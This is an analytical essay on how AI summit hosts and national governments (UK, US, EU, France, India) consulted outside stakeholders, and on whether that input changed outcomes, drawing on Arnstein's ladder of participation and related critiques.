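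Governments also renamed two themes, changing "Safe and Trusted AI" to "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" to "Access for Social Empowerment". The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "inclusion", "risk" or "rights". Governments most likely chose this wording to reach agreement. The United States had refused to sign in Paris, reportedly in part because of the references to inclusivity, but it endorsed the New Delhi text, which had none, as did the United Kingdom. If so, one reluctant government affected the wording more than the whole engagement track did.

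The final list has 92 endorsements, including the EU and a UN agricultural fund, compared with 61 signatories in Paris. Millennium Post's *AI for All*, which initially reported 88 endorsements, puts the number of participating countries at about 118. So the process produced wide agreement, but on a text that required very little of its endorsers.

Even the host's main argument for the summit reached the declaration only in part. At the ministry's briefing, its secretary, S. Krishnan, defended India's approach by saying that other countries feared AI would be "controlled by a small set of companies", and that the remedy was to give every country access to computing power, models and data. The declaration includes wider access but does not mention control by a few companies. A month before the summit, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, wrote that the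 theme of democratisation might challenge the concentration of computing power and data, but warned that it might instead shrink to more computing for everyone. They were also wary of "box-checking participatory channels" and asked whether civil society should take part at all, though they thought the summit's language gave critics an opening.

People disagree about whether safety got a fair hearing. In BOOM's *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit*, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute says that people in the corridors discussed risks such as loss of control more urgently than ever, but that these risks didn't reach the official outcome. Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* argues that the summit didn't drop safety, because the discussions dealt with harms for which there is already evidence, such as bias and threats to online safety. Both accounts of the discussions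 can be right, but Mozilla's argument is weaker for the declaration, which leaves out bias and online safety too.

### Who ran the programme

*India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026) examined 793 public events in the programme India published. Gupta found that central and state government bodies helped organise about 40% of the sessions, and that multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35%. Apar Gupta founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, and Sinha attributes the analysis to the foundation.

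This leaves about a quarter of the events, or roughly 200, for people outside government and industry. Critics usually cite the first two figures as evidence of exclusion, and they fairly describe who dominated the programme. But Paris had around 100 side events in total, so people outside government and industry probably ran more sessions in New Delhi than at any earlier summit. It's hard to be sure, because Gupta doesn't explain how he classified events with several organisers. He also counted events rather than seats, speakers or hours, so a ministerial plenary and a workshop for 20 people would each count once.

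Gupta also did what he calls a "rough keyword analysis" of the programme. He found words such as "innovation", "growth" and "scale" everywhere, while "human rights", "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of high-level plenaries. He gives no counts. A session with a bland title can still be critical, and he wrote the day before the summit opened, so he couldn't check what speakers said.

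Sinha's best evidence is the unequal access to heads of government. Company heads had a CEO Roundtable and a place in the Leaders' Plenary, but civil society had no plenary with comparable access. Sinha argues that both France and India treated their summits as trade events for attracting investment, and by that standard he judges New Delhi a success, with more than $200 billion expected over two years. A host with that aim has good reason to give investors its best slots.

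Rights groups also faced a difficulty because some of their evidence concerned the host. Amnesty International has investigated facial recognition in Hyderabad, and an automated system in the state of Telangana that it says shut thousands of people out of welfare. After the summit, Amnesty's *Global/India* (2026) described strong engagement on rights with civil society and affected communities as "woefully absent from the start". That is an overstatement if it means nobody tried, since the Global Network Initiative and its partner had been urging the government to make room for civil society since March 2025, and their convening became an official satellite event. But the declaration supports Amnesty's specific complaint about engagement on rights. Gupta thought Indian groups took relatively little part, and linked this to the shrinking space for human rights work in the country.

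### Open until Thursday

New Delhi was the first summit in the series that was not invite-only. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, report a recorded attendance of 600,000. Shaastra's *Scaling the summit* (2026) reports over 500,000 "footfalls" in six days. A footfall is presumably one entry, so a student who came on four days would count four times. Brock, who was there, heard rumours of 150,000 attendees, which would fit Shaastra's figure if the average visitor came three or four times. The two larger figures probably include people who came for the large technology exhibition on the same site, so they are a poor measure of how many people discussed AI policy, and comparing them with the 100 places at Bletchley is not very informative.

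Still, the first days were open in a way no earlier summit had been. Brock saw busloads of women from rural villages, long queues at the women's security checks, and overcrowded rooms for sessions on open technology. She found the selected content representative. Her organisation ran a panel and a workshop inside the summit. Other groups met nearby, including IT for Change, an Indian non-profit, which held a discussion with the Australian government about who controls the data in public digital systems.

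The largest civil society gathering took place over two days at the start of the week. On 16 February close to 300 academics and activists held a closed meeting, and on the 17th more than 400 people attended the satellite event, by the organisers' count. Sarkar (2026) writes in *Multistakeholderism in AI Governance* that they held over 21 sessions, on subjects such as privacy harms that might otherwise have fallen outside the summit's discussions. In the published breakdown for the second day, government officials made up 13% of participants. Google and Amazon were among that day's sponsors.

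By then the working groups had finished, and the leaders' text was probably close to final, so these sessions came too late to change much. They could still influence officials for the next summit, and the Global Network Initiative planned to discuss the lessons with the Swiss.

Alanoca and Okolo report that civil society organisations were shut out of the main discussions on Thursday 19 February, the day of the Prime Minister's speech, while the heads of the big technology companies attended. Their source is Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official who had applauded the decision to open the summit to a wider public. She made her criticisms on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had scheduled for the last session of the last day, in a distant room.

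Jeni Tennison, who runs Connected by Data, made a similar complaint in Deccan Herald, writing that organisers had added women to panels at the last minute and that the main day's programme left no time for dialogue or dissent. She thought the students were there to boost the numbers. Brock had seen the village women's presence as a sign that all of society was represented, but attending for a day is not the same as taking part in the discussion. Neither account includes the views of the students or the women. BehanBox's *We need to remove the halo around AI* (2026) concluded that communities themselves had been missing, along with evidence and specifics.

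Some of the exclusion was accidental. Fortune's *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that police closed roads for visiting dignitaries, stranding speakers, delegates and journalists across the city and often making them miss their own events.

Security explains why most visitors had to stay outside on Thursday, since the government expected 15 to 20 heads of government. But the government also expected more than 40 chief executives, and a dozen people from unions and rights groups would hardly have posed a greater risk. India was also following earlier hosts, which, as Deshmukh and colleagues point out, had reserved a day for governments and companies.

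Tennison compares the Indian process unfavourably with Bletchley, even though her organisation helped coordinate the open letter against that summit in 2023. She still calls Bletchley exclusive, but now thinks it came closest to bringing AI's promoters face to face with their critics, because a few civil society groups sat at the roundtables with ministers and company heads. In her view, the chair's summary showed those groups' influence. If she is right, the few critics at Bletchley had more influence than the much larger number of participants in New Delhi.

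### Voices from the Global Majority

New Delhi was also the first summit hosted by a country of the Global Majority, meaning Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, where most people live. The Global Network Initiative and its partner identified 52 civil society leaders, mostly from these regions, and supported their attendance. Foreign ministries from the same regions could join working groups months before the summit. For governments and well-connected organisations, this was an improvement on Paris.

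The dates made it harder for some people to attend. Alanoca and Okolo note that the summit coincided with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, a serious mistake for an event meant to represent Asia and the Middle East.

Few African governments sent senior representatives. In *India AI Impact Summit*, Lillian Nalwoga, who writes for the African digital policy organisation CIPESA, counts only the leaders of Mauritius and Seychelles and ministers from Egypt, Kenya, Rwanda and Togo. She adds that African civil society, academics and business leaders were largely sidelined. She reports that only 11 African countries endorsed the declaration, and suggests that India either consulted Africans too little or chose an agenda that didn't match their priorities.

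The final list actually has 12 African countries, out of more than 50. Nigeria, South Africa and Ghana, whose AI plans Nalwoga describes with approval, are all missing. But of the six countries she names as sending a head of state or a minister, all except Togo endorsed the text. The low total therefore probably reflects who came to New Delhi more than opposition to the text, which contained little to oppose.

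Nalwoga herself mentions that many African countries lack the money to attend global policy meetings consistently. Travel grants help but don't remove the imbalance. At the satellite event on 17 February, which the organisers designed to raise the profile of the Global Majority, about 56 participants came from Africa and about 71 from North America.

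## How do governments handle outside input on national AI policy?

When governments consult on AI policy at home, they often leave a better record than summit hosts. The hosts of Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi didn't say which suggestions they had rejected. But the British government responded question by question to the answers it received in a consultation on AI regulation, and the White House published more than 10,000 comments on its plans. Experts published several drafts of the EU's code for large AI models as they wrote it, so outsiders could see what changed.

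| Process | What people responded to | Who took part | What the organisers published | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK white paper on AI regulation, March to June 2023 | 33 questions about a proposed framework | 359 written submissions, plus meetings | A summary and a reply for each group of questions | The government kept its framework, with some changes |
| US Senate AI Insight Forums, autumn 2023 | Set topics, behind closed doors | More than 150 invited experts | Names and written statements | A Senate roadmap, May 2024 |
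| EU code of practice, September 2024 to July 2025 | Successive drafts | About 1,000 participants | The drafts and the final code | The European Commission approved the code |
| US AI Action Plan, February to March 2025 | A request for priority actions | 10,068 respondents | The comments | A plan, July 2025 |
| French AI and digital council, December 2025 to January 2026 | Questions about AI and the council's priorities | 6,122 respondents | A statistical summary | The council's work programme for 2026 |

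### Britain's reply to 359 submissions

In March 2023, seven months before the Bletchley summit, the British government published a white paper (a formal statement of planned policy) on regulating AI. Under the plan, existing regulators would apply a common set of principles, each in its own field, and central government would coordinate them. Officials asked 33 questions about the plan, 12 multiple-choice and 21 open-ended.

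In its February 2024 response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government said it had received 409 written responses and discarded 50 as duplicates, blanks or spam. It also reported engaging with 364 "individuals". That figure is the sum of 278 people at roundtables, 42 stakeholders at presentations, 28 bilateral meetings and 16 regulators, so officials seem to have counted some meetings and institutions as people.

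Most of the written responses came from businesses, trade associations and trade unions, which officials appear to have put in a single category. This makes it hard to tell whether officials listened to unions more in this consultation than before Bletchley. The list of respondents is only a partial check, because it includes only those who used the online form and agreed to publication. Several respondents from the creative industries sent identical or nearly identical answers about copyright. Officials included them all and warned that the sample might not represent public opinion.

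Officials defined their terms more carefully than their colleagues who summarised the events before Bletchley. They used "some" to mean between a tenth and a fifth of respondents, and "a small number" to mean fewer than ten people. Readers could tell when most respondents had agreed with a proposal, and then check what the government did about it.

One proposal was a legal duty on regulators to take the AI principles into account. Most respondents agreed that it would strengthen regulators' mandates, and around a third wanted further legislation as well. The government welcomed the support but did not introduce the duty. It had said in the white paper that it expected to do so after a trial period without legislation, and it kept to that plan, promising not to "rush to legislate". Officials cited other respondents' fears that introducing the duty too quickly could disrupt innovation.

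The government was more willing to change its mind about a pool of AI experts whom all regulators could share. The white paper had proposed the pool, and a majority of respondents thought it the best way to fill gaps in regulators' knowledge. Citing feedback from regulators, officials nevertheless decided to look for a more effective arrangement, and announced £10 million to build up regulators' skills. Going against the majority was probably sensible, because the regulators would have to use the experts and knew more about what they needed than most respondents did. A host that simply counted answers would have overlooked the regulators' feedback.

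Respondents also strongly supported a regulatory "sandbox", in which firms can test products under regulators' supervision. The government instead funded a pilot advice service run by four regulators. Officials said the responses helped persuade them that advice across several regulators would be more useful than a scheme for one sector. But they left out the data access and product accreditation that some respondents wanted, because those would suit supervised testing, which the pilot did not offer.

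Respondents had repeatedly asked for specific rules on the most capable general-purpose models. The government now accepted that existing law was unlikely to cover the developers of these models well enough, and said it was considering binding requirements for them. Respondents had also objected to using computing power to decide which models the rules should cover, since it is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Officials engaged with this argument and agreed to look at capabilities where possible. They kept computing power as a possible proxy, because some controls might have to apply before anybody knew what a model could do. But by February 2024 the government had also hosted a summit on these models, so its interest in regulating them can't be attributed to the consultation alone.

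In *High hopes but little movement for public sector AI use regulation* (Sanchez-Graells, 2024), the legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells found "very little movement" from the original proposals and a lot of self-congratulation. He was right about the overall framework, which barely changed. A government that consults on a detailed draft has usually already chosen its main approach, so people who reject it are likely to be disappointed, however carefully the government replies.

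### Ten thousand comments on the American plan

The American government asked a much broader question and published far more of the answers. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days to sustain American dominance in the technology. The White House's science office then asked anyone interested which priority actions the plan should include. It had received 10,068 relevant responses by the 15 March deadline. NITRD (2025), a federal office that coordinates computing research, put them online after removing sensitive or proprietary material. The White House (2025) presented the volume as a sign of Americans' deep interest in AI.

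The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, used AI to sort the comments. Its *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) found that 93% came from individuals and that around 95% of those concerned copyright, often its effect on artists. Individuals' comments about copyright therefore made up nearly nine in ten of the total. About 40% of the individuals were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym.

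The think tank dismissed over 90% of the individual submissions as very short and without substance, and drew its 4,784 policy recommendations mainly from 721 organisations. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper, also used AI to sort the comments but discarded only 485 of the 10,068 as unserious, off-topic or too vague. The two analyses presumably used different definitions of substance. An illustrator who writes two angry sentences about companies training models on her work tells the government clearly what she objects to, even if she doesn't propose a policy.

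The Harvard paper's categories need careful reading. Carvão and colleagues put 9,318 comments under "civil society", a category that includes individuals, industry associations and companies outside technology, such as PepsiCo and JPMorgan. They also sorted respondents by their general view of AI. Two AI models that they compared on this task agreed about 85% of the time, so perhaps one label in seven depended on which model did the sorting. They then refined their instructions to reduce such errors. A more serious fault is that they call the comments a "representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI". The comments can't represent the country's opinions, because they came from ten thousand people who chose to write in, mostly about copyright.

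According to the paper, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a patchwork of state AI laws, and OpenAI and Google explicitly wanted federal rules to override them. Few large technology companies argued for stronger safety measures. Anthropic was the main exception, proposing that the government require developers to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence that their models posed them. IFP counted 605 recommendations about gathering evidence of AI's risks, but found that frontier developers as a group tended to avoid the subject.

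The White House released its plan on 23 July 2025. IAPP's *AI in every home*, from a professional association for privacy specialists, compares the plan with the 755 comments that did not come from individuals. The plan includes AI education, more energy and data centres, and closer work between government and business, all of which many organisations had requested. It leaves out a national privacy law and limits on high-risk uses of AI, which they had also frequently requested. The plan is advisory, but on the same day the President signed three executive orders that bind federal agencies.

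IAPP attributes other parts of the plan to the administration's own priorities, including its campaign against "woke AI". In two cases the comments suggest otherwise. IAPP thought the White House went further than commenters had asked when it promised to speed up permits partly by cutting environmental regulation, but IFP lists narrower environmental reviews among the main infrastructure requests. IAPP also counted pressure on the states as a new idea, citing the plan's instruction that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award some federal money. Companies had asked for a federal override of state rules, which is a stronger measure with much the same aim. The plan was therefore probably closer to the industry's wishes than IAPP's comparison suggests.

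The plan does not mention copyright. Trump did address it in his speech that day, siding with those who feared that strict enforcement would hold back innovation. The thousands of individuals who had written about copyright learned the President's view, but the plan gave no reasons for omitting the subject. The British government, with 359 submissions to read, could reply to each group of questions. A full reply to 10,068 comments would have been much more work, but most of them raised the same complaint, so a page on copyright would have answered thousands of people.

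These comments also can't substitute for consultation on later policy. The request covered only the action plan and closed more than eighteen months before the White House's 29 September 2026 accord with AI companies.

### The Senate's guest list

The US Senate took the opposite approach in 2023 and chose whom to hear. That autumn, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three other senators held nine AI Insight Forums, which were private discussions among invited experts. Schumer's team avoided the format of a committee hearing.

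Campaigners had been excluded from earlier AI meetings, and the rules for the first forum, on 13 September, also kept most senators from participating. Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023) reports that Schumer and the three senators would question the guests, while other senators could not speak or ask questions. The guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates. Several senators, including Elizabeth Warren, objected to technology executives advising the Senate behind closed doors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023).

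One participant told Fortune (2023) that he thought meeting privately had kept the discussion focused, because no senator was trying to produce a partisan clip for television. He also saw around 80 congressional staff taking notes, and senators from outside the group dropping in to listen. This is a fair argument for excluding cameras, but it doesn't explain why other senators couldn't ask questions when there were no cameras in the room.

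Critics also complained that the guest lists were unbalanced. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* counted 21 attendees at the forum on national security. Two came from civil society groups, one from a union, and most of the rest from technology and defence. But the tracker describes this forum as perhaps the least balanced of the nine, so it's a poor guide to the series. The four senators, who called themselves the Senate AI Working Group, said they had aimed to include civil society and academia at each forum, from AI researchers to unions and civil rights leaders.

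The senators published their roadmap for AI policy in May 2024, with a full list of the forums' attendees and links to their written statements. Many people had criticized the forums for secrecy, but this record was much better than the one the British government left of its 24 events before Bletchley. Outsiders still couldn't hear the discussion, but they could compare each guest's written requests with the senators' recommendations.

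Many of them disliked the roadmap. Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected the reactions in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. Some people in industry praised it, including IBM's chief executive. The reactions don't prove that the guest lists determined the recommendations, since cautious senators might have made the same ones after hearing from a more balanced group. But because the senators had met privately with famous executives, critics could easily blame those meetings for anything they disliked.

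### Who got to comment on the EU code

The European Union let outsiders comment on its code of practice for general-purpose AI while experts were still writing it. The voluntary code helps companies that provide general-purpose AI models comply with their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. In September 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 13 independent experts to draft the code. They chaired four working groups and revised the text in response to comments.

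Reports usually put the number of participants at about 1,000. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, says that over 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest and that the Commission's AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying and relied partly on unnamed insiders, but they also obtained companies' confidential lobbying papers, which are better evidence than complaints from people who felt ignored.

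The AI Office reportedly invited model providers to dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the groups. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported guest list. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and sources said they never received the minutes the organisers had promised.

At the larger meetings, everyone else had to submit questions in advance through an online platform, where participants voted on them. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. People couldn't unmute themselves or write in a chat, so during the meeting they could respond only with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and didn't get one. She wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up afterwards, hoping to find allies.

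Civil society groups eventually got their own workshop, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free expression group, said the organisers told the groups that only minor changes were still possible.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, rejected the charge of favouritism. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes him as saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had an equal chance to contribute, by the same routes. This is hard to reconcile with workshops for model providers only. The Commission could reasonably have argued that the companies should have different access because they knew best what was technically feasible and would have to follow the rules, but Regnier denied that their access was different.

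Google complained in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers, who made up less than a tenth of the approved organisations. But a few dozen companies in a workshop with the chairs can explain their objections and answer questions in a way that hundreds of organisations competing for ten questions can't. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society.

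The companies also got changes they had asked for. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that providers of the most advanced models had to assess and reduce. Google and Microsoft, in identical words, asked the experts to make it optional, and the third draft did so. The copyright rules also became softer. Providers no longer had to do "copyright due diligence" on other people's datasets, and only had to make reasonable efforts to find out about them.

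This is the clearest match between a request and a result among the national and EU processes here, but it doesn't prove that the lobbying papers caused the changes. The experts may have agreed with the companies that the second draft went beyond the AI Act, or they may have responded to wider political pressure, since the American government was also attacking the code. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows that the experts also dropped numerical performance indicators and strengthened the commitments on reporting. They warned participants not to expect the indicators to return.

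Companies had more leverage than most other participants because they could refuse to sign the code. It was voluntary, but the Commission would have been embarrassed if no major developer had signed. Meta had already announced in February that it would not sign. Some civil society groups considered withdrawing, and Reporters Without Borders did, but others stayed because they feared the text would be even weaker without them. Their departure would have somewhat reduced the Commission's legitimacy, but the code could have worked without them.

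As the drafting drew to a close, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) also complained, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, that the Commission had shown the latest version only to a few leading American companies. Paul Nemitz is a former senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, which helped run the consultations before the Paris summit. They argued that the Commission had overestimated the companies' power, because the Commission could make the code the official route to compliance even if nobody signed. Companies that stayed out would still have to obey the AI Act and show that their own methods worked as well as the code's.

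The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after its original deadline. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had led work on the AI Act, said that providers had "obtained important concessions" but that he and a colleague had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. So the companies didn't win everything, and at least some of the resistance came from elected politicians. The Commission and the board of EU member states judged the code adequate for helping companies to comply, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

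Meanwhile, the two campaign groups had examined the consultants that the AI Office hired to support the drafting: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). Sources told the campaigners that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments, which could affect what the experts noticed. Wavestone had helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, and it won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells AI services, and CEPS's paying members included the biggest technology companies. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that in June 2025 the groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about Wavestone and Intellera. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could still be a political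 problem. Nobody has shown that the consultants distorted a comment, but the Commission could have removed much of the suspicion by publishing the comments alongside the summaries.

### France asks what to work on

France's Council for AI and Digital Technology (CIANum), which advises the government, consulted the public before setting its 2026 agenda. In 2025 the council replaced the body that had helped run the consultations before the Paris summit. From December 2025 to 12 January 2026, it asked people online how they felt about AI, what the state should do, and which subjects the council should take up.

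The consultation received 6,122 responses. In *Digital Technology is a Collective Matter* (2026), CIANum warned of a "community bias", meaning that some groups had responded in much greater numbers than others. Managers and senior professionals made up 45% of respondents, manual workers 0.4% (about 24 people) and farm workers 0.25% (about 15). The council added that almost a third of the French population has difficulty with digital technology, and promised not to rely only on online methods in future.

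This bias partly shows in the results. The official analysis, *Synthèse de la consultation* (Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique, 2026), puts enthusiasm for digital technology and AI at 44%, but senior managers were 15 points more enthusiastic than other occupational groups. A more typical sample would probably have been less enthusiastic. The *Synthèse* also reports that AI worried manual workers professionally but that, "paradoxically", they were more inclined to see it as a personal opportunity. The sample included about 24 manual workers, so five people answering differently would have moved the result by around 20 points.

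The council was less careful in reporting the responses. It announced that 61% of respondents saw technological dependency as a "critical threat". In the official analysis, 61% is the share who picked dependence on non-European companies as one of three economic subjects for the council to prioritize, which doesn't mean they considered it a critical threat. The council also reported that 75% saw digital technology as a potential threat to democracy. The figures in the analysis add up to 84%, and most of those respondents thought other threats were more serious.

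CIANum says it has adopted the respondents' priorities and is using them to guide its projects, though it doesn't link any particular project to the answers. This is more believable than similar claims from summit hosts because the council asked while it was still choosing its subjects. It could also act on the answers more easily, since it can decide what to study without persuading other governments or AI companies. However, the government doesn't have to follow the council's advice. Respondents seem to have understood this, since many wanted the council to draft laws and regulations that politicians could use without changes.

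## How can one tell whether a consultation changed anything?

The French council says it adopted its respondents' priorities, and officials in London and New Delhi made similar claims about their summits. Critics of those summits call the consultations symbolic. Both sides make causal claims, usually without much evidence.

A consultation is symbolic if the host would have reached the same result without it and still takes credit for letting people shape that result, even if the officials are sincere. A host that listens, keeps its plan and explains why has not run a symbolic consultation, because it doesn't claim that anybody changed its mind. Tokenism is a different fault. It means hearing people without giving them any power over the result, and an observer can see it in the rules of the process before anyone has spoken. A token consultation can still change the result if a participant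 happens to persuade an official.

### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (1969) is the best-known account of tokenism. She had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, an American federal programme for run-down neighbourhoods. She ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens had over the final plan.

| Rung | Arnstein's group | What participants can do |
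|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Run the programme themselves |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Outvote officials, or veto their plans |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Negotiate with officials under rules that neither side can change alone |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Advise, while officials keep the right to decide |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Give their opinions |
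| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Hear about the plans |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Attend sessions meant to "cure" them |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Lend their names to committees that officials use to win support |

Most pre-summit consultations belong on the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder. Arnstein thought consultation could be a legitimate step towards fuller participation, but if officials offered nothing else, she called it a "window-dressing ritual" in which they measured success by how many people came to meetings or answered a questionnaire. Summit hosts still publish such figures. The expert groups that advised India's organisers were probably on the fifth rung. AI companies have come closest to the sixth, because a host has to negotiate with them over any voluntary commitment. Their high position is awkward, because Arnstein designed the ladder for people with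 little power and some of these companies are among the world's richest.

One of her examples is a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, where about 300 residents wanted to know why they had not helped write the city's application for Model Cities money. The officials in charge asked for a show of hands on each part of the application, such as a health clinic. An observer compared this to "asking who favors motherhood". The French public's 85% vote for common ethics and governance has a similar weakness, although the French participants had at least written the proposals.

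Arnstein's example from Denver is more encouraging. The city's planners assumed that poor residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education classes. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners dropped the classes and agreed to set up credit institutions. Arnstein classed consultation as a form of tokenism, but here it led planners to replace a bad plan with a better one.

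Arnstein knew the ladder was crude. She wrote that the real world might have 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless were a single bloc.

### Participation-washing

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned AI researchers against "participation-washing". Their examples show that they meant an organisation inviting people to take part and using their involvement to make its own plans look legitimate or to get something of value from them. They pointed to development agencies that manufacture the consent of local communities, and to companies that hold "co-creation" sessions with customers to collect product ideas.

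The paper mainly adds to Arnstein the idea that participation is work. People who label images or solve puzzles to prove they aren't robots improve AI systems, usually without pay or acknowledgement. Sloane and colleagues wanted developers to ask these people for consent and offer to pay them. The same reasoning applies to a summit. A union officer who writes a submission gives the host her expertise and lends it her union's name. The host benefits from both even if officials barely read the submission.

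They also observed that consultation workshops can become performative once cities require them before approving a building project. AI summits have no such requirement, so a host that runs an empty consultation has chosen to, presumably because it looks better than not consulting.

### Is more power always better?

The main objection to the ladder is that it treats more power for participants as better in every case. Partly for this reason, Archon Fung, who teaches public policy at Harvard, called it "obsolete and defective" as an analytical tool in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* (2006). He argued that Arnstein had merged the question of how much influence people have with the question of how much they ought to have, and that in some settings an advisory role suits the public better than full control. He borrowed an example from the philosopher John Dewey, who said that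 the man who wears the shoe knows best where it pinches. If he is consulted for that knowledge, he only needs to report the problem, and the shoemaker can fix it.

Fung proposed describing a process by who takes part, how they discuss and decide, and how their conclusions connect to public action. The ladder covers only the last of these. A process can rank high on the ladder and still be unfair if the wrong people take part.

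Tritter and McCallum (2006), in *The snakes and ladders of user involvement*, made a related criticism after looking at health services in five countries. They thought that Arnstein's emphasis on power left out the different kinds of knowledge patients and professionals bring, and that for some people taking part is a goal in itself.

Fung's objection is convincing for AI summits. People who answer an open call are unelected and not accountable to those who didn't take part. If the French government had bound itself to Make.org's results, a few hundred self-selected voters could have decided national policy on AI in hospitals. But the objection doesn't excuse a host that promises people influence and gives them none. Even if the public's role should be advisory, it is reasonable to expect officials to consider the advice.

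### Four tests

Instead of asking how high participants climbed, one can ask four questions about each consultation.

The first thing to check is whether the matter was still open when the consultation took place. This has to be checked separately for the themes, the programme, the declaration and any new initiatives, because a host settles them at different times. For instance, Milligan and Deutsch reported that British officials aimed to settle the final wording of the Bletchley declaration by 25 October 2023, the same day the Royal Society's scientists met.

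The second question is whether the host published the input it received in enough detail for outsiders to compare it with the result. The third is whether the host replied to participants, explaining what it had accepted and why. A reply makes officials answerable for their choices, but it is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because officials can credit participants with something the government had already planned.

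The last question is whether the result would have differed without the input. Nobody can rerun a summit without the consultation, so the answer is always a judgment. The best evidence is drafts from before and after the consultation, together with a request specific enough that few other people would have made it. One also has to look for other explanations for any change, especially the host's own plans.

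A process can do well on the first three questions and badly on the fourth if the host honestly considers every suggestion and rejects them all. The opposite can also happen, when a remark at a private meeting changes an official's mind without leaving any record.

| Test | Bletchley | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Objectives closed; programme still open for two of the four partner events | Themes closed; initiatives under them still open | Themes open to MyGov respondents, but closed before most pre-summit events |
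| Record | A summary that doesn't link points to events | Vote totals, grouped ideas and the experts' recommendations | MyGov comments and working-group results; little from most of the 300 events |
| Reply | General "next steps" | None from the government; one organiser's estimate that the summit implemented 55% of the recommendations | A general claim that comments shaped the themes |
| Counterfactual | Possible for the roundtable on social risks | Plausible for the energy leaderboard; unlikely for Current AI | Likely for details of some working-group products; unclear for the themes |

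All three hosts did worst at replying to participants, though this is the easiest fault to fix. The British came closest to a proper reply, but they mostly listed work already under way. In the chair's summary of the summit, the UK government said that the conversations held beforehand had "allowed for substantive, practical discussion". That polite acknowledgement does not show participants what happened to their suggestions.

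The Paris summit shows why one should judge each of a summit's products separately. The consultations may have influenced one or two initiatives, but Komaitis wrote that the final communiqué came from "government-only input" and that governments did not deal directly with other participants on the first day. If that is right, the public's votes probably had no effect on the communiqué's wording.

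### Where the scientific report came from

The International AI Safety Report looks like the best example of something the British consultation produced. In its summary of the events before Bletchley, last updated on 31 October 2023, the UK government wrote that there would be "significant benefit in a synthesised assessment of the globally available evidence base". Two days later, the countries at the summit agreed to support such an assessment, led by Yoshua Bengio. Someone reading only these two documents might well conclude that participants had asked for the report and the government had delivered it.

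But the summary doesn't attribute the idea of a synthesised assessment to participants. Officials wrote that some participants had mentioned the need for a clearer picture of the risks, and they also inferred this need from the "sheer range of views" they had heard and from people's admissions that they weren't sure. They then proposed the assessment in the government's own voice as a way to meet that need, and added that the UK would be well placed to lead the work.

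The officials already had that solution. On 19 October, Milligan and Deutsch described papers that the British had circulated with a draft declaration dated 16 October. One contained a proposal for academics from different countries, nominated by the countries attending the summit, to write an annual "state of the science" report summarising existing research on AI safety. This was close to the final design. The journalists don't date that paper separately, so it may be slightly older or newer than the draft, but it existed by 19 October.

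Also on 19 October, the Financial Times published *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. They proposed that the summit create an International Panel on AI Safety. Like the UN's climate panel, it would do no research of its own and make no policy proposals. Scientists would run it, and it would regularly report on what AI could do and where it was heading.

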